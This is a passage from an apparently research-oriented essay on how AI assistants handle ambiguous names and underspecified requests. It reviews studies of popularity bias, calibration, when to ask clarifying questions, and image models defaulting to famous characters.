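None of these experiments both measured how likely a speaker was to mean each candidate and let listeners ask about a clear favourite. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick let people ask, and established that Reagan was better known than Stockman, but they didn't measure how likely a speaker was to mean Reagan. Frank and Goodman and Sikos and colleagues measured how likely each object was, but their listeners couldn't ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues allowed questions, but no cabinet in their kitchen was more likely than the others. Shared names add a further complication. *What's in a Name?* points out that a speaker who uses a proper name has to know that the listener knows the thing by that name, unlike a speaker who says "this flower".

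A better experiment would start with speakers whose intended meaning is known. Researchers could give 1,000 people a goal that involves a place called Paris, with 800 wanting the French capital and 200 wanting the town in Texas, and let them write to an assistant in their own words. The researchers could then measure how often each group writes only "Paris", which the earlier calculation for Paris had to assume. Repeating the experiment with splits of 600 to 400 and 950 to 50 would show how these results change as one candidate becomes more dominant.

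Other people would then play the assistant and could answer, answer with a stated assumption, ask, or cover both cities. If a question cost them 15 cents and a wrong answer cost a dollar, the threshold for answering without asking would again be 0.85. Suppose that, with the 800 to 200 split, 90% of those who wrote only "Paris" meant the capital. Participants who knew the split and considered what speakers leave out would mostly answer, while those who relied on the split alone would mostly ask. Telling some participants that the speaker lives in Texas, and others that the speaker lives in London, would help show whether they consider the speaker's community or only their own knowledge. The original speakers should also rate the replies, because people who don't mind a passer-by asking "Which one?" may mind software asking it.

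## Whether a model's guess about the referent can be trusted

In the hotel example, the assistant should answer without asking for clarification when the probability that the user means the French capital is above 0.85. The rule is only as reliable as the model's estimate of that probability, which can be wrong in two ways. The model may have no context and rely on a prior that doesn't suit the user, as when it answers "George Washington" to someone who asks in Indonesian who the first president was. Or it may have clear context and choose the famous candidate anyway, as when it takes "England" in a football report to mean the country instead of the national team.

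More information about the user can correct a wrong prior. Popularity bias, the tendency to favour well-known candidates even when the context points to another, is harder to correct this way, because the model already has information it isn't using.

### What the prior measures

A language model learns what is famous largely from how often people write about it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of that text, and had two of the models judge which of two items was more popular. Rankings based on the larger model's judgments had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts, compared with 0.76 for Wikipedia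 page views. For the half of the sample that the text mentions least, the correlation was 0.31 for the model's judgments and 0.10 for page views.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training text shapes these judgments more than real-world popularity does. The judgments are clearly linked to the text, but the researchers compared everything with counts from that text, so these correlations don't show how closely the judgments match page views. They also filtered out alternative names that commonly refer to something else, so the study shows which things the models rate as famous but not which one they would choose when several share a name.

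Even a model that tracked mentions perfectly would be measuring the wrong quantity, because people don't ask about things in proportion to how often others write about them. For example, 99% of the mentions of Paris in the training text might concern the French capital, but that share would include novels, history books and old news, which are weak evidence of what a particular user wants now.

### Whose fame counts

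A model's defaults are easiest to see when the answer to a question depends on the country and the question doesn't name one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 such questions to 32 models in 12 languages, including "What is the emergency phone number?" In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of the models' replies. Some countries share that answer, but it was correct only 26% of the time on average.

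That difference overstates how often the models guessed wrong, because a reply that lists several countries' answers counts toward the 50% if it includes the American one. In 17.5% of replies, the models gave the correct local answer and added the American one, which wastes a little of the reader's time. More seriously, they replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5% of replies. In another 8.7%, they preferred an answer that the United States shares with some of the language's countries. For example, they might answer "911" to a question in Spanish about the emergency number, which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.

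Within a language, the models favoured countries with many speakers. In Spanish, for example, Mexico and Argentina appeared more than an equal share of the time, and Honduras and Bolivia less. Mor-Lan and colleagues treat this as a bias because their standard gives every country equal weight. But a model that has to guess should favour Mexico over Honduras, because Mexico has more than ten times as many people and presumably sends many more questions. The models may even have favoured large countries too little, since a tenfold increase in population added only 0.19 to a country's score, on a scale where 1 means an equal share.

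Language is weaker evidence about location than it seems. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. With no added instructions, the American models assumed US rules for 29% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 43% of the Chinese ones. In most other replies, they compared countries or stayed general.

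When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, the seven models together assumed US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. The instruction gave no information about where the user was, so models that had been cautious were now guessing. The three models built by Chinese developers assumed US rules for 81% of the English prompts under this instruction, so the default evidently doesn't depend on the developer's country.

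The 74.5% figure may not be too high, because US rules are the best single guess if most people who send such questions in English live in the United States. The audit didn't measure where users live. A Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese needs German rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model that doesn't know the user's location either ask for it or say which country's rules it is describing.

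Fame also depends on profession. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports how well 36 models recognise various people and products. A model counted as recognising someone only if it gave a correct, specific fact that it could not have guessed from the question. Only about one model in eight recognised a typical gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, while nearly all could describe a popular open-source tool. Even within a profession, fame only partly predicts recognition, since citation counts explain about a third of the variation in whether models recognise a researcher.

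A mathematician may well be asking about a medallist who doesn't appear in the model's training data. The model can't give any probability to that person, so it divides all the probability among the candidates who do appear. If the data includes only one person with that name, the model will give that person nearly all the probability and may be wrong. Assistants have attached a notorious person's history to a private citizen with a similar name, and some of these mistakes have led to lawsuits.

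The user's age matters similarly. For someone who grew up with the films of the early 2000s, "the Spider-Man actor" is Tobey Maguire, while a teenager is more likely to mean Tom Holland. The model's guess also depends on when its training text ends. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, when OLMo's text ends, because later events can make something much more popular, as with Greenland. A model without access to recent news still guesses based on what was popular before its training text ended.

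### When the question identifies the less famous candidate

Popularity bias is clearest when a question contains enough information to identify the referent. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduces AmbER, a test built from sets of people or things that share a name. For instance, a president and a musician are both named Abe Lincoln, and "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about the musician. Chen and colleagues ran nearly 80,000 queries of this kind through retrieval systems, which search Wikipedia for the article that contains the answer.

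The best system, Bootleg, ranked the right article first for 77% of questions about the most popular person with a particular name and 59% of questions about others who shared the name. A simple word-matching system did so for 28% and 7%. That system had learned nothing about fame, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it did better on famous people because their articles are longer and contain more matching words. The questions were clear enough that seven people, who tried about 120 of them and chose from three articles each time, picked the right one almost every time.

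Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six language models on 49 names that can mean either a company or something else, such as Jaguar, Apple and Boeing. They first confirmed that all the models could describe both meanings when told which one. Next, they had the models sort the names into groups to see which meaning each model preferred. For animal names, the models preferred the animal. Finally, they asked for a fact that applies to only one meaning, such as the founding year of Jaguar, and checked whether the reply was about that meaning.

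The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time when it was their preferred one and 75% of the time when it wasn't. Naming the type, as in "company Jaguar", raised these figures to 99% and 85%. But when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral still replied that Boeing is a corporation. The models had already learned both meanings, so training them on more facts would not have solved the problem. The test was small, however, and some prompts, such as a request for the gender of Amazon, are unlike what users normally type.

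*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) introduced ShadowLink, a test that covers names where one meaning overshadows another, as Rome the city overshadows *Rome* the television series. All the systems in that study did much worse on overshadowed meanings. People did equally well on both kinds of meaning, according to *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022).

In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with current language models. A search component finds 16 candidates, and the model reads the passage and picks one or none. With an ordinary keyword search, GPT-5.4-mini scored 86.8 on famous meanings and 74.8 on overshadowed ones. With a search component trained for the task, the model scored 84.8 and 83.8 respectively.

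| Test | System | Famous or preferred meaning | Less famous or less preferred meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbER, questions about people | Word matching | 28% | 7% |
| AmbER, questions about people | Bootleg | 77% | 59% |
| Names shared with companies, type not given | Average of six models | 85% | 75% |
| Names shared with companies, type given | Average of six models | 99% | 85% |
| ShadowLink | GPT-5.4-mini with keyword search | 86.8 | 74.8 |
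| ShadowLink | GPT-5.4-mini with trained search | 84.8 | 83.8 |

Popularity bias looks almost absent in the last row partly because the trained search happened to favour the overshadowed meanings. It included the right candidate for 95.4% of them and 89.6% of the famous ones. Dividing each score by that share roughly estimates how often the model chose correctly when the right candidate was available. This gives about 95% for famous meanings and 88% for overshadowed ones. The same calculation for keyword search gives 94% and 89%. Better search found more of the right candidates, but the model was still less accurate when the right one was less famous.

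Polat and colleagues found that in several match reports, GPT-5.4-mini chose England the country, even though the England football team was on the list and the context clearly described a game. The model also often picked a wrong candidate when the right one was missing. With keyword search, it rejected all the candidates in only 45% of such cases.

Models sometimes overcome a strong prior. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which describes a database built from a language model's knowledge, gives the example of a passage about mythology that mentions Mercury. The system correctly chose the Roman god, although it had recorded the name 53 times for the planet and only 16 times for the god.

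Reasoning before choosing appears to help when a model is dealing with unfamiliar material. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compares small models that wrote out their reasoning with models that only scored each candidate. On the kind of text the models had trained on, reasoning introduced about as many errors as it corrected. On wikis about fictional worlds such as *Star Trek*, it corrected an error in 9.2% of cases and introduced one in 3.2%. On ShadowLink's overshadowed meanings, the best of the larger reasoning models trained for the paper was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the scoring model of similar size.

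Adding a search engine is a less dependable remedy. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that retrieval systems also struggle with rarely mentioned subjects, so they may fail on the same requests as the model. Using a language model to expand the search query can carry the model's preferences into the search. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) reports that expansion usually helped less with highly ambiguous queries. Only one combination of methods beat plain search for both popular and less popular interpretations, and it rewrote the query instead of adding likely answers or keywords.

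### Location and stored memories

An assistant that knows where a user lives can better guess the referent, provided that it uses that information. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested something similar by adding a label such as "Locale: Mexico" to each question, but some models still gave the American answer. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, American answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. These models made fewer mistakes overall, so they didn't necessarily give more American answers, but the pattern suggests that this kind of error is especially persistent. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) finds similar persistence in writing style, where asking for British English reduces American usage but doesn't always remove it.

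Smaller hints can also suggest a country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding single words to a prompt, such as "baguette" for France or "rickshaw" for Bangladesh, to see which ones lead a model to answer for that country. Such hints could help an assistant infer a user's surroundings, but they could also mislead it if, for example, a user in Dhaka has just asked for a baguette recipe.

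How much a user's location should change the guess depends on the request. Suppose the prior for the French capital is 0.9, and a user's profile says they live near Paris, Texas. If they ask where to buy a lawnmower in Paris, that profile might be 1,000 times as common among people who mean the town as among people who mean the capital. The odds in favour of the capital then fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%. But if the same user asks for flights to Paris, the profile is weak evidence for Texas, because few people need to fly to a town they live near, and an assistant that always chose the nearest Paris would get the request wrong.

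A stored memory can also be out of date. Suppose 100 users ask an assistant for a hardware store in Paris, and the assistant has a note for each one saying that they live near Paris, Texas. The note is correct for 80 of them, and 79 of those mean the town. The other 20 have moved away, and 18 of them mean the French capital, so 81 users in total mean the town. An assistant that trusted every note would be about 99% sure of Texas and wrong nearly one time in five. If a wrong answer is as bad as in the hotel example, the assistant should ask which Paris the user means, since 0.81 is below the threshold of 0.85.

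### When 0.9 means 0.9

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. When it gives the leading candidate a probability of 0.9, the user should have meant that candidate about 90% of the time. If the figure is only 75%, the model is overconfident, and an assistant that follows the hotel rule will answer when it should ask.

A model can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident for some users. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the French capital for 1,000 requests about Paris. Of these, 800 come from users around the world, and 760 of them (95%) mean the capital. The other 200 come from users in north-east Texas, and 140 of them (70%) mean the capital. The model's 0.9 is exactly right overall, since 900 of the 1,000 requests mean the capital, but it is too high for the Texans. With the losses from the hotel example, answering the Texans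 without asking which Paris they mean loses an average of 0.30 per user, twice as much as asking.

Confidence can also be useful without being calibrated. Haffoudhi and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores for its top two candidates. A randomly selected correct choice had a larger gap than a randomly selected incorrect one 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the setting. An assistant could use this gap to decide which requests to ask about first, but not how many to ask about, because a model can rank its guesses well while overstating its confidence in all of them.

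The closest evidence on whether models become less confident when fame is misleading comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied how famous the wrong options were while keeping each question and its correct answer the same. Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least famous choices to 3% for the most famous.

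The design exaggerates that fall, because in some versions of the questions every wrong option was more famous than the right one. A safer comparison is between random wrong options and famous ones. Accuracy fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% with famous ones for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some smaller models did no worse with famous options, and Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous but irrelevant answer can be easier to rule out. Each question had one correct answer, so the results don't show how confident a model should be about which Michael Jordan a user means.

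To measure that, a developer has to find out what users meant. The developer could record the model's probability for each candidate when a request arrives and, before showing an answer, ask a random sample of users which candidate they meant. The choices should include "something else", to catch referents missing from the model's list. The developer could then group the requests by recorded probability and check whether about 90% of users in the 0.9 group meant the leading candidate. The developer should repeat the check for each country, language and product, since an average can hide groups like the Texans.

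Other measurements are easier to collect but can mislead. Counting users' corrections makes a model look better than it is, because some people don't notice a wrong answer and others leave without complaining. Counting how often a model answers about each candidate doesn't reveal the probabilities it assigns them, because a model that assigns the French capital a probability of 0.6 and always picks the most likely candidate will choose it every time. Simulated users, as in a method called Intent-Sim, are likely to share the prior of the model that simulates them.

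If users in the 0.9 group meant the leading candidate only 80% of the time, the developer could have the assistant treat 0.9 as 0.8. This would correct the average, but 0.8 would still be too high for the Texans, and the change would not make a model choose the England team in a match report.

It is also harder to check whether a model meets a high threshold. The non-refundable booking required a probability of 0.985. Over 100 requests, a model that is right 98.5% of the time makes 1.5 mistakes on average and one that is right 97% of the time makes three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 2,000 requests, the averages are 30 and 60, a clear difference. Few shared names will attract 2,000 bookings from one region, so a developer would have to combine many names, and the combined figure could hide the ones the model gets wrong most often. A model's own estimate of 0.99 is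 therefore a poor reason to skip confirming the city before paying.

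## Whether models ask at the right moments

A model that correctly gives the French capital a probability of 0.6 still has to decide whether to ask or answer. In the hotel example it should ask which Paris the user means, while at 0.99 it should answer. Most models answer in both cases. This does little harm when a famous candidate is by far the most likely, but models also answer without asking when no candidate is. Telling them to ask more often leads to many unnecessary questions.

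### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. Of these, 575 had several plausible readings. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o recognised 80%. But when GPT-4o answered the same questions, it asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9%.

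The models recognized ambiguity less well than the 80% suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did this for 62% of the clear questions. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 725 of the 1,000 questions, 263 of which were already clear. Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two kinds apart, calling 70% of ambiguous questions and 68% of clear ones ambiguous.

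Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely asked for clarification, and it was no better at choosing when to ask. It asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and a slightly smaller share of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers also supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, it asked less often but chose better, asking on 2.4% of ambiguous questions and 0.5% of clear ones.

The models seem able to detect when a name is shared. When they explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", more often than people did.

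The models probably asked less often because the prompt told them to answer and because they were already old. The newest, GPT-4.1, came out about a year before the paper.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also tend to answer before asking for clarification. Dutta and colleagues gave them AmbigQA questions with no hint that anything was ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. Only 30.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions.

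The test's design makes those low percentages almost inevitable. The test contains 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings in total, and it treats each reading as a separate user. A model that picked one reading per question and never asked would satisfy 1,142 of the 3,649 users, or 31%. It would get the same score even if 95% of real users meant the reading it picked. The results therefore show that these models still answer first, but not whether that is a mistake when a request has a famous candidate.

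Dutta and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. Its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The share of conversations without any of the three faults dropped to 24.6%. Models sometimes asked users to confirm what they had already understood, or questioned a name that the user had fully specified. A more detailed prompt, which the researchers refined by reviewing failed conversations, raised the share of fault-free conversations to 39.5%.

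Dutta and colleagues also observed popularity bias, in which models chose the American version over the British one, or the film over the radio series, even when the user explicitly wanted the other. Asking more questions would not fix this, because a user who has already said which one they mean shouldn't have to answer a question about it.

Models ask far more often when the task offers them an explicit choice between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) gave ten models this choice in 6,120 short simulated conversations. Some began with a request that could refer to several people or things, such as "Who is the real Spider-Man?" For these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 65% of the time and GPT-4.1 62%, but DeepSeek-V3 only 26%.

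By the third turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asking clarifying questions 47% of the time and GPT-4.1 27%. Luo and colleagues count this as asking too little, because their simulated users had so far given only vague, irrelevant, contradictory or false replies. That standard is debatable for everyday requests, because someone who has twice given a vague reply may not know the answer and may prefer that the model make its best guess and state its assumption.

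The same models asked for clarification too often in other conversations. When a simulated user declined to clarify, the models should have answered, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered only 37% of the time after a user had given a precise reply. A user who had already said they meant the French capital would understandably be annoyed by a second question.

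Asking a relevant question helps only if the model can use the reply. *FinInteract* (2026) tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on ambiguous financial questions. Only one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was clearly more accurate when it could ask the user for clarification, though the test used just 50 questions per condition. GPT-4o, tested separately, asked an average of 4.7 questions and almost always touched on the right kind of ambiguity, but 87% of its errors after asking were refusals to commit to an answer.

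### When one reading dominates

Rarely asking clarifying questions is a fault only if the questions would have helped. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out that "She's from Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. They tested AmbigQA questions in two ways to measure how much this matters.

Zhang and Choi measured how much clarification helped GPT-3 under two weightings of the possible readings. When every reading counted equally, GPT-3 gave the intended answer 22.7% of the time without clarification and 40.8% with it, a gain of 18.1 percentage points. They then used the answers that annotators had originally given to each question as a rough sample of what people meant. Under this more realistic weighting, GPT-3 scored 51.8% without clarification and 61.8% with it, so the gain fell by almost half, to 10 points.

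This supports answering directly when one candidate is famous. It doesn't justify asking for clarification on clear questions as often as on ambiguous ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, or answering just as readily when two readings are equally likely.

Zhang and Choi measure whether a system asks at the right moments by letting it ask about only 10%, 20% or 30% of requests. The system has to rank requests by how much a question is likely to help, and the researchers count how many more answers are correct. The best requests to ask about are those the model would get wrong now and right after clarification. Asking about "Boston" would waste a question because the model's guess is almost certainly right. Asking would also be a waste if the model lacks the necessary fact, since it would be wrong either way.

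### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi's method for ranking requests is called Intent-Sim. The model first writes a clarifying question. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that reading. Finally, the method calculates the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread:

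Entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. In one example, someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The model asks whether they mean awards won or nominations, and 80% of the simulated users mean awards won. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50. It would be 0 if all the replies agreed and 0.69 if they split evenly between the two readings. The system uses its budget on the requests with the highest entropy.

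With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, asking about the 10% of requests that Intent-Sim ranked highest produced 17% of the improvement that came from asking about all of them, and asking about the top 30% produced 49%. Choosing requests at random would have produced 10% and 30%. An older method, which samples several answers to the original question and measures how much they disagree, did equally well at both percentages. Across three tasks and several models, Intent-Sim was best at identifying useful questions in four of six combinations, but usually by a small margin.

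The number of questions per extra correct answer is less encouraging. This test mixed clear and ambiguous requests, and the accuracy figures imply that asking about every request would have added about 4.7 correct answers per 100. Asking about only 30 of every 100 therefore added about 2.3, or one for every 13 questions. By the threshold rule, asking at that rate is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than 13 times as bad as a question. Current models should need fewer questions per extra correct answer, because GPT-3 still got many requests wrong after clarification.

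Intent-Sim also works poorly when the famous candidate is likely but not certain. Suppose the model gives the French capital a probability of 0.9. Ten simulated users who followed that probability would all choose the capital about 35% of the time. But Zhang and Choi sampled replies at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely replies even more likely. If the choice comes down to a single word, this setting raises 0.9 to about 0.99, and all ten users choose the capital 88% of the time. The entropy is then 0, even though the model gave Texas some probability.

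This matters little for a list of hotels, where a probability of 0.9 is high enough to answer, but a great deal for the non-refundable room, which needed 0.985. Entropy doesn't measure the stakes, so the method ranks both requests the same. A developer could sample more replies at a higher temperature and multiply the chance of each mistake by the harm it would do.

Intent-Sim has not done well in later tests. When Dutta and colleagues used it with GPT-5.4, 29.6% of conversations were free of faults, slightly fewer than with no guidance. In Luo and colleagues' test, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of correct choices from 71% to 62% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 58% to 60%.

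### Why training discourages questions

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. Su and Cardie blame this for the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it, since raters tend to prefer a reply that looks immediately useful. Their experiment didn't test that explanation, but it is plausible.

Suppose a user asks where Michael Jordan studied, and is equally likely to mean the basketball player or the researcher. A rater who knows which one the user meant gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, while asking "Which Michael Jordan do you mean?" scores 0, even though the model could answer correctly in its next reply. Training on these ratings teaches the model to guess instead of asking.

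If the rater scores the whole conversation and deducts 0.1 for each question, asking earns 0.9 and guessing still earns 0.5. Only the scoring has changed, but the model now learns to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) make the same point about single replies in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, and they trained a model in a setting where a question gets credit for the answer it leads to.

### Paying for useful questions

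Khebour and Krishnaswamy turned a collection of shopping conversations into a guessing game. A simulated customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?" in a shop full of jackets. The model sees a list of objects the request could fit, with details such as brand, price and position. It can ask up to three questions, each about one detail, or name an object and end the game. A right answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

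With these numbers, answering immediately is better than asking only when the model's best guess has a probability above 0.95. If that probability is p, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, while asking a question that settles the matter earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, compared with 0.9 for asking.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without training or any explanation of the game, it asked a question on 52% of the requests that didn't need one and on only 26% of those that did. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the customer's basket or help with something else. It earned less than it did when told to answer immediately.

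Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model to imitate an ideal questioner, which knew the right object and always asked about the most informative detail. Their own method, BACE, keeps that trained model fixed and has it write one possible question and one possible answer at each turn. A smaller component, the chooser, estimates the total reward from each and picks the one with the higher estimate. BACE also keeps a list of the objects that still fit the customer's replies. Only the chooser learns from the game's rewards, so this stage of training changes when the system asks but not how the model writes its questions and answers.

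| Approach | Correct answers | Questions per request | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, game not explained | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Always answer immediately | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Ask only when confidence is below 0.6 | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Ask one question every time | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Imitate the ideal questioner | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

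BACE's advantage over imitation is tiny overall and comes from the hardest requests. On the 48 requests that needed at least three questions or could not be settled, it asked the ideal number and named the right object 56% of the time, compared with 48% for imitation. Two established reinforcement learning methods scored 25% and 20%, so rewarding the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when to stop. BACE's practical advantage is that its chooser learns from outcomes alone, although the model that writes its questions first had to learn from the ideal questioner.

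Deciding when to ask was unusually easy in this game. A clear request came with a list of one object and an ambiguous request with a longer list, so the model could decide from the list's length alone. Imitating just 150 example conversations was enough for it to learn this almost perfectly. In ordinary use, an assistant asked about Michael Jordan isn't given a list of the people with that name.

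The game also rarely had an obvious favourite. On requests that needed one question, the model that always answered immediately was right only 40% of the time. BACE could therefore do well with the simple rule of asking while more than one candidate remains, which it followed in more than 99% of its decisions. That rule would work badly for Paris because it would always require a question. If 99% of users mean the capital, answering immediately earns 0.98 and asking earns 0.9.

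A developer could keep the same rewards but choose the simulated users' referents in proportion to what real users mean, so that of 1,000 simulated users who type "Paris", 990 want the capital and ten want the Texas town. A model that maximised its reward would then answer about Paris and ask about the jackets. Its training would also have to include requests where a wrong guess does more harm, such as bookings, or it would learn to use a threshold of 0.95 for every request.

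### Questions the model can use

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that whether a model asks should also depend on what it knows. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it allows, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers a particular model can give. For a model that knows only the 2016 film, this question has a world ambiguity of two and a model ambiguity of one.

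Their method, CircleClar, estimates the second number by testing whether the model can reproduce its own answers. The model lists every plausible answer several times. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer should be correct, for example by adding "1967", and then answers the new question several times. An answer counts if the model reliably gives it again. A model with no answers that count should say it doesn't know, a model with one should give it, and a model with two or more should ask.

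CircleClar recovered the models' answers best in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It also chose between answering, asking and abstaining better overall than models instructed to follow the rule. Intent-Sim and most of the other methods detected model ambiguity at close to chance, but they were designed to detect ambiguity in the question itself.

The threshold rule can include what the model knows. Let k be the chance that the model will answer correctly once the user has chosen the less likely candidate. If the model is reliable about the leading candidate, and a wrong answer is equally bad before and after a question, asking is worthwhile when

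(1 − p) × k × L > q

As before, p is the probability of the leading candidate, L is the loss from a wrong answer and q is the burden of asking a question. Let k measure how well the model knows the less likely candidate, and suppose p is 0.8, L is 1 and q is 0.15. If k is 1, the model gains 0.2 from asking, which is more than q, so it should ask. If k is 0.5, it gains only 0.1, so it should answer and state its assumption. A model that can search the web has a higher k for many obscure candidates, so it has more reason to ask than if it relied on memory alone.

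CircleClar's own rule leaves out p. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all the answers a model can give as equal, however unlikely some readings are. They also found that larger models can give more of the valid answers, so under this rule a better-informed model would ask more questions, including about the lesser-known people called Neymar. A model that knew of only one Michael Jordan would never ask which one a user meant, even if the user said they didn't mean the basketball player. Such a model can still recognise that another Michael Jordan exists, and it would be more honest to say that it doesn't know about them.

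### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes every file on it. This is close to the reasoning behind expected regret, because deleting files is much harder to undo than sorting them into folders.

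That year's guidance also covered ordinary replies. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Mowshowitz, lists among its rules a guideline to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Models don't reliably state their assumptions, as Xu and colleagues found with database questions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. For the user near Paris, Texas, that evidence could include a stored location, which may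 show which Paris they mean or may be out of date.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. For underspecified requests, the list of hotels and the non-refundable room would be a more useful pair of examples because only the stakes differ.

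## Requests that describe one famous character without naming it

Someone who asks about "Paris" means a particular place, but someone who asks an image model for "a video game plumber" may not have a particular plumber in mind. The model still has to choose details the request leaves open, such as whether the plumber has a moustache, and it often draws Mario.

That is a sensible choice if most people who write the phrase want Mario. But anyone who wanted Mario could have typed "Mario", so the same RSA reasoning that favoured the famous candidate for "Paris" can count against Mario here.

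### How two words produce Mario

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, named this effect indirect anchoring. They found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. They tested 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries on four open image models, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and a video model, and took most of their measurements on the open model Playground v2.5.

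To find the words that trigger each character, the researchers had GPT-4 list 50 keywords for it and write descriptions of about 60 words that left out its name. They then ranked the keywords in three ways. The first used the image model's text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers, and ranked keywords by how close their numbers were to the name's. The second counted how often each keyword appeared alongside the name in large text collections, including LAION-2B, a set of image captions. The third took the words that a language model listed first.

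A second model, GPT-4V, judged whether each image contained a recognisable copyrighted character. It agreed with the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of a sample of 200 images. Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt was the character's name and about 24 when it was a 60-word description. The five words that appeared most often with the name in LAION captions were enough for about 20 characters, and using 20 such words worked better than the full description.

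The success of caption words suggests why a model draws Mario for people who didn't ask for him. Captions describe pictures that already exist, and a picture captioned "video game plumber" is probably of Mario. But captions, like mentions of Paris in training text, are weak evidence of what a user wants. The user may want a picture that nobody has drawn yet.

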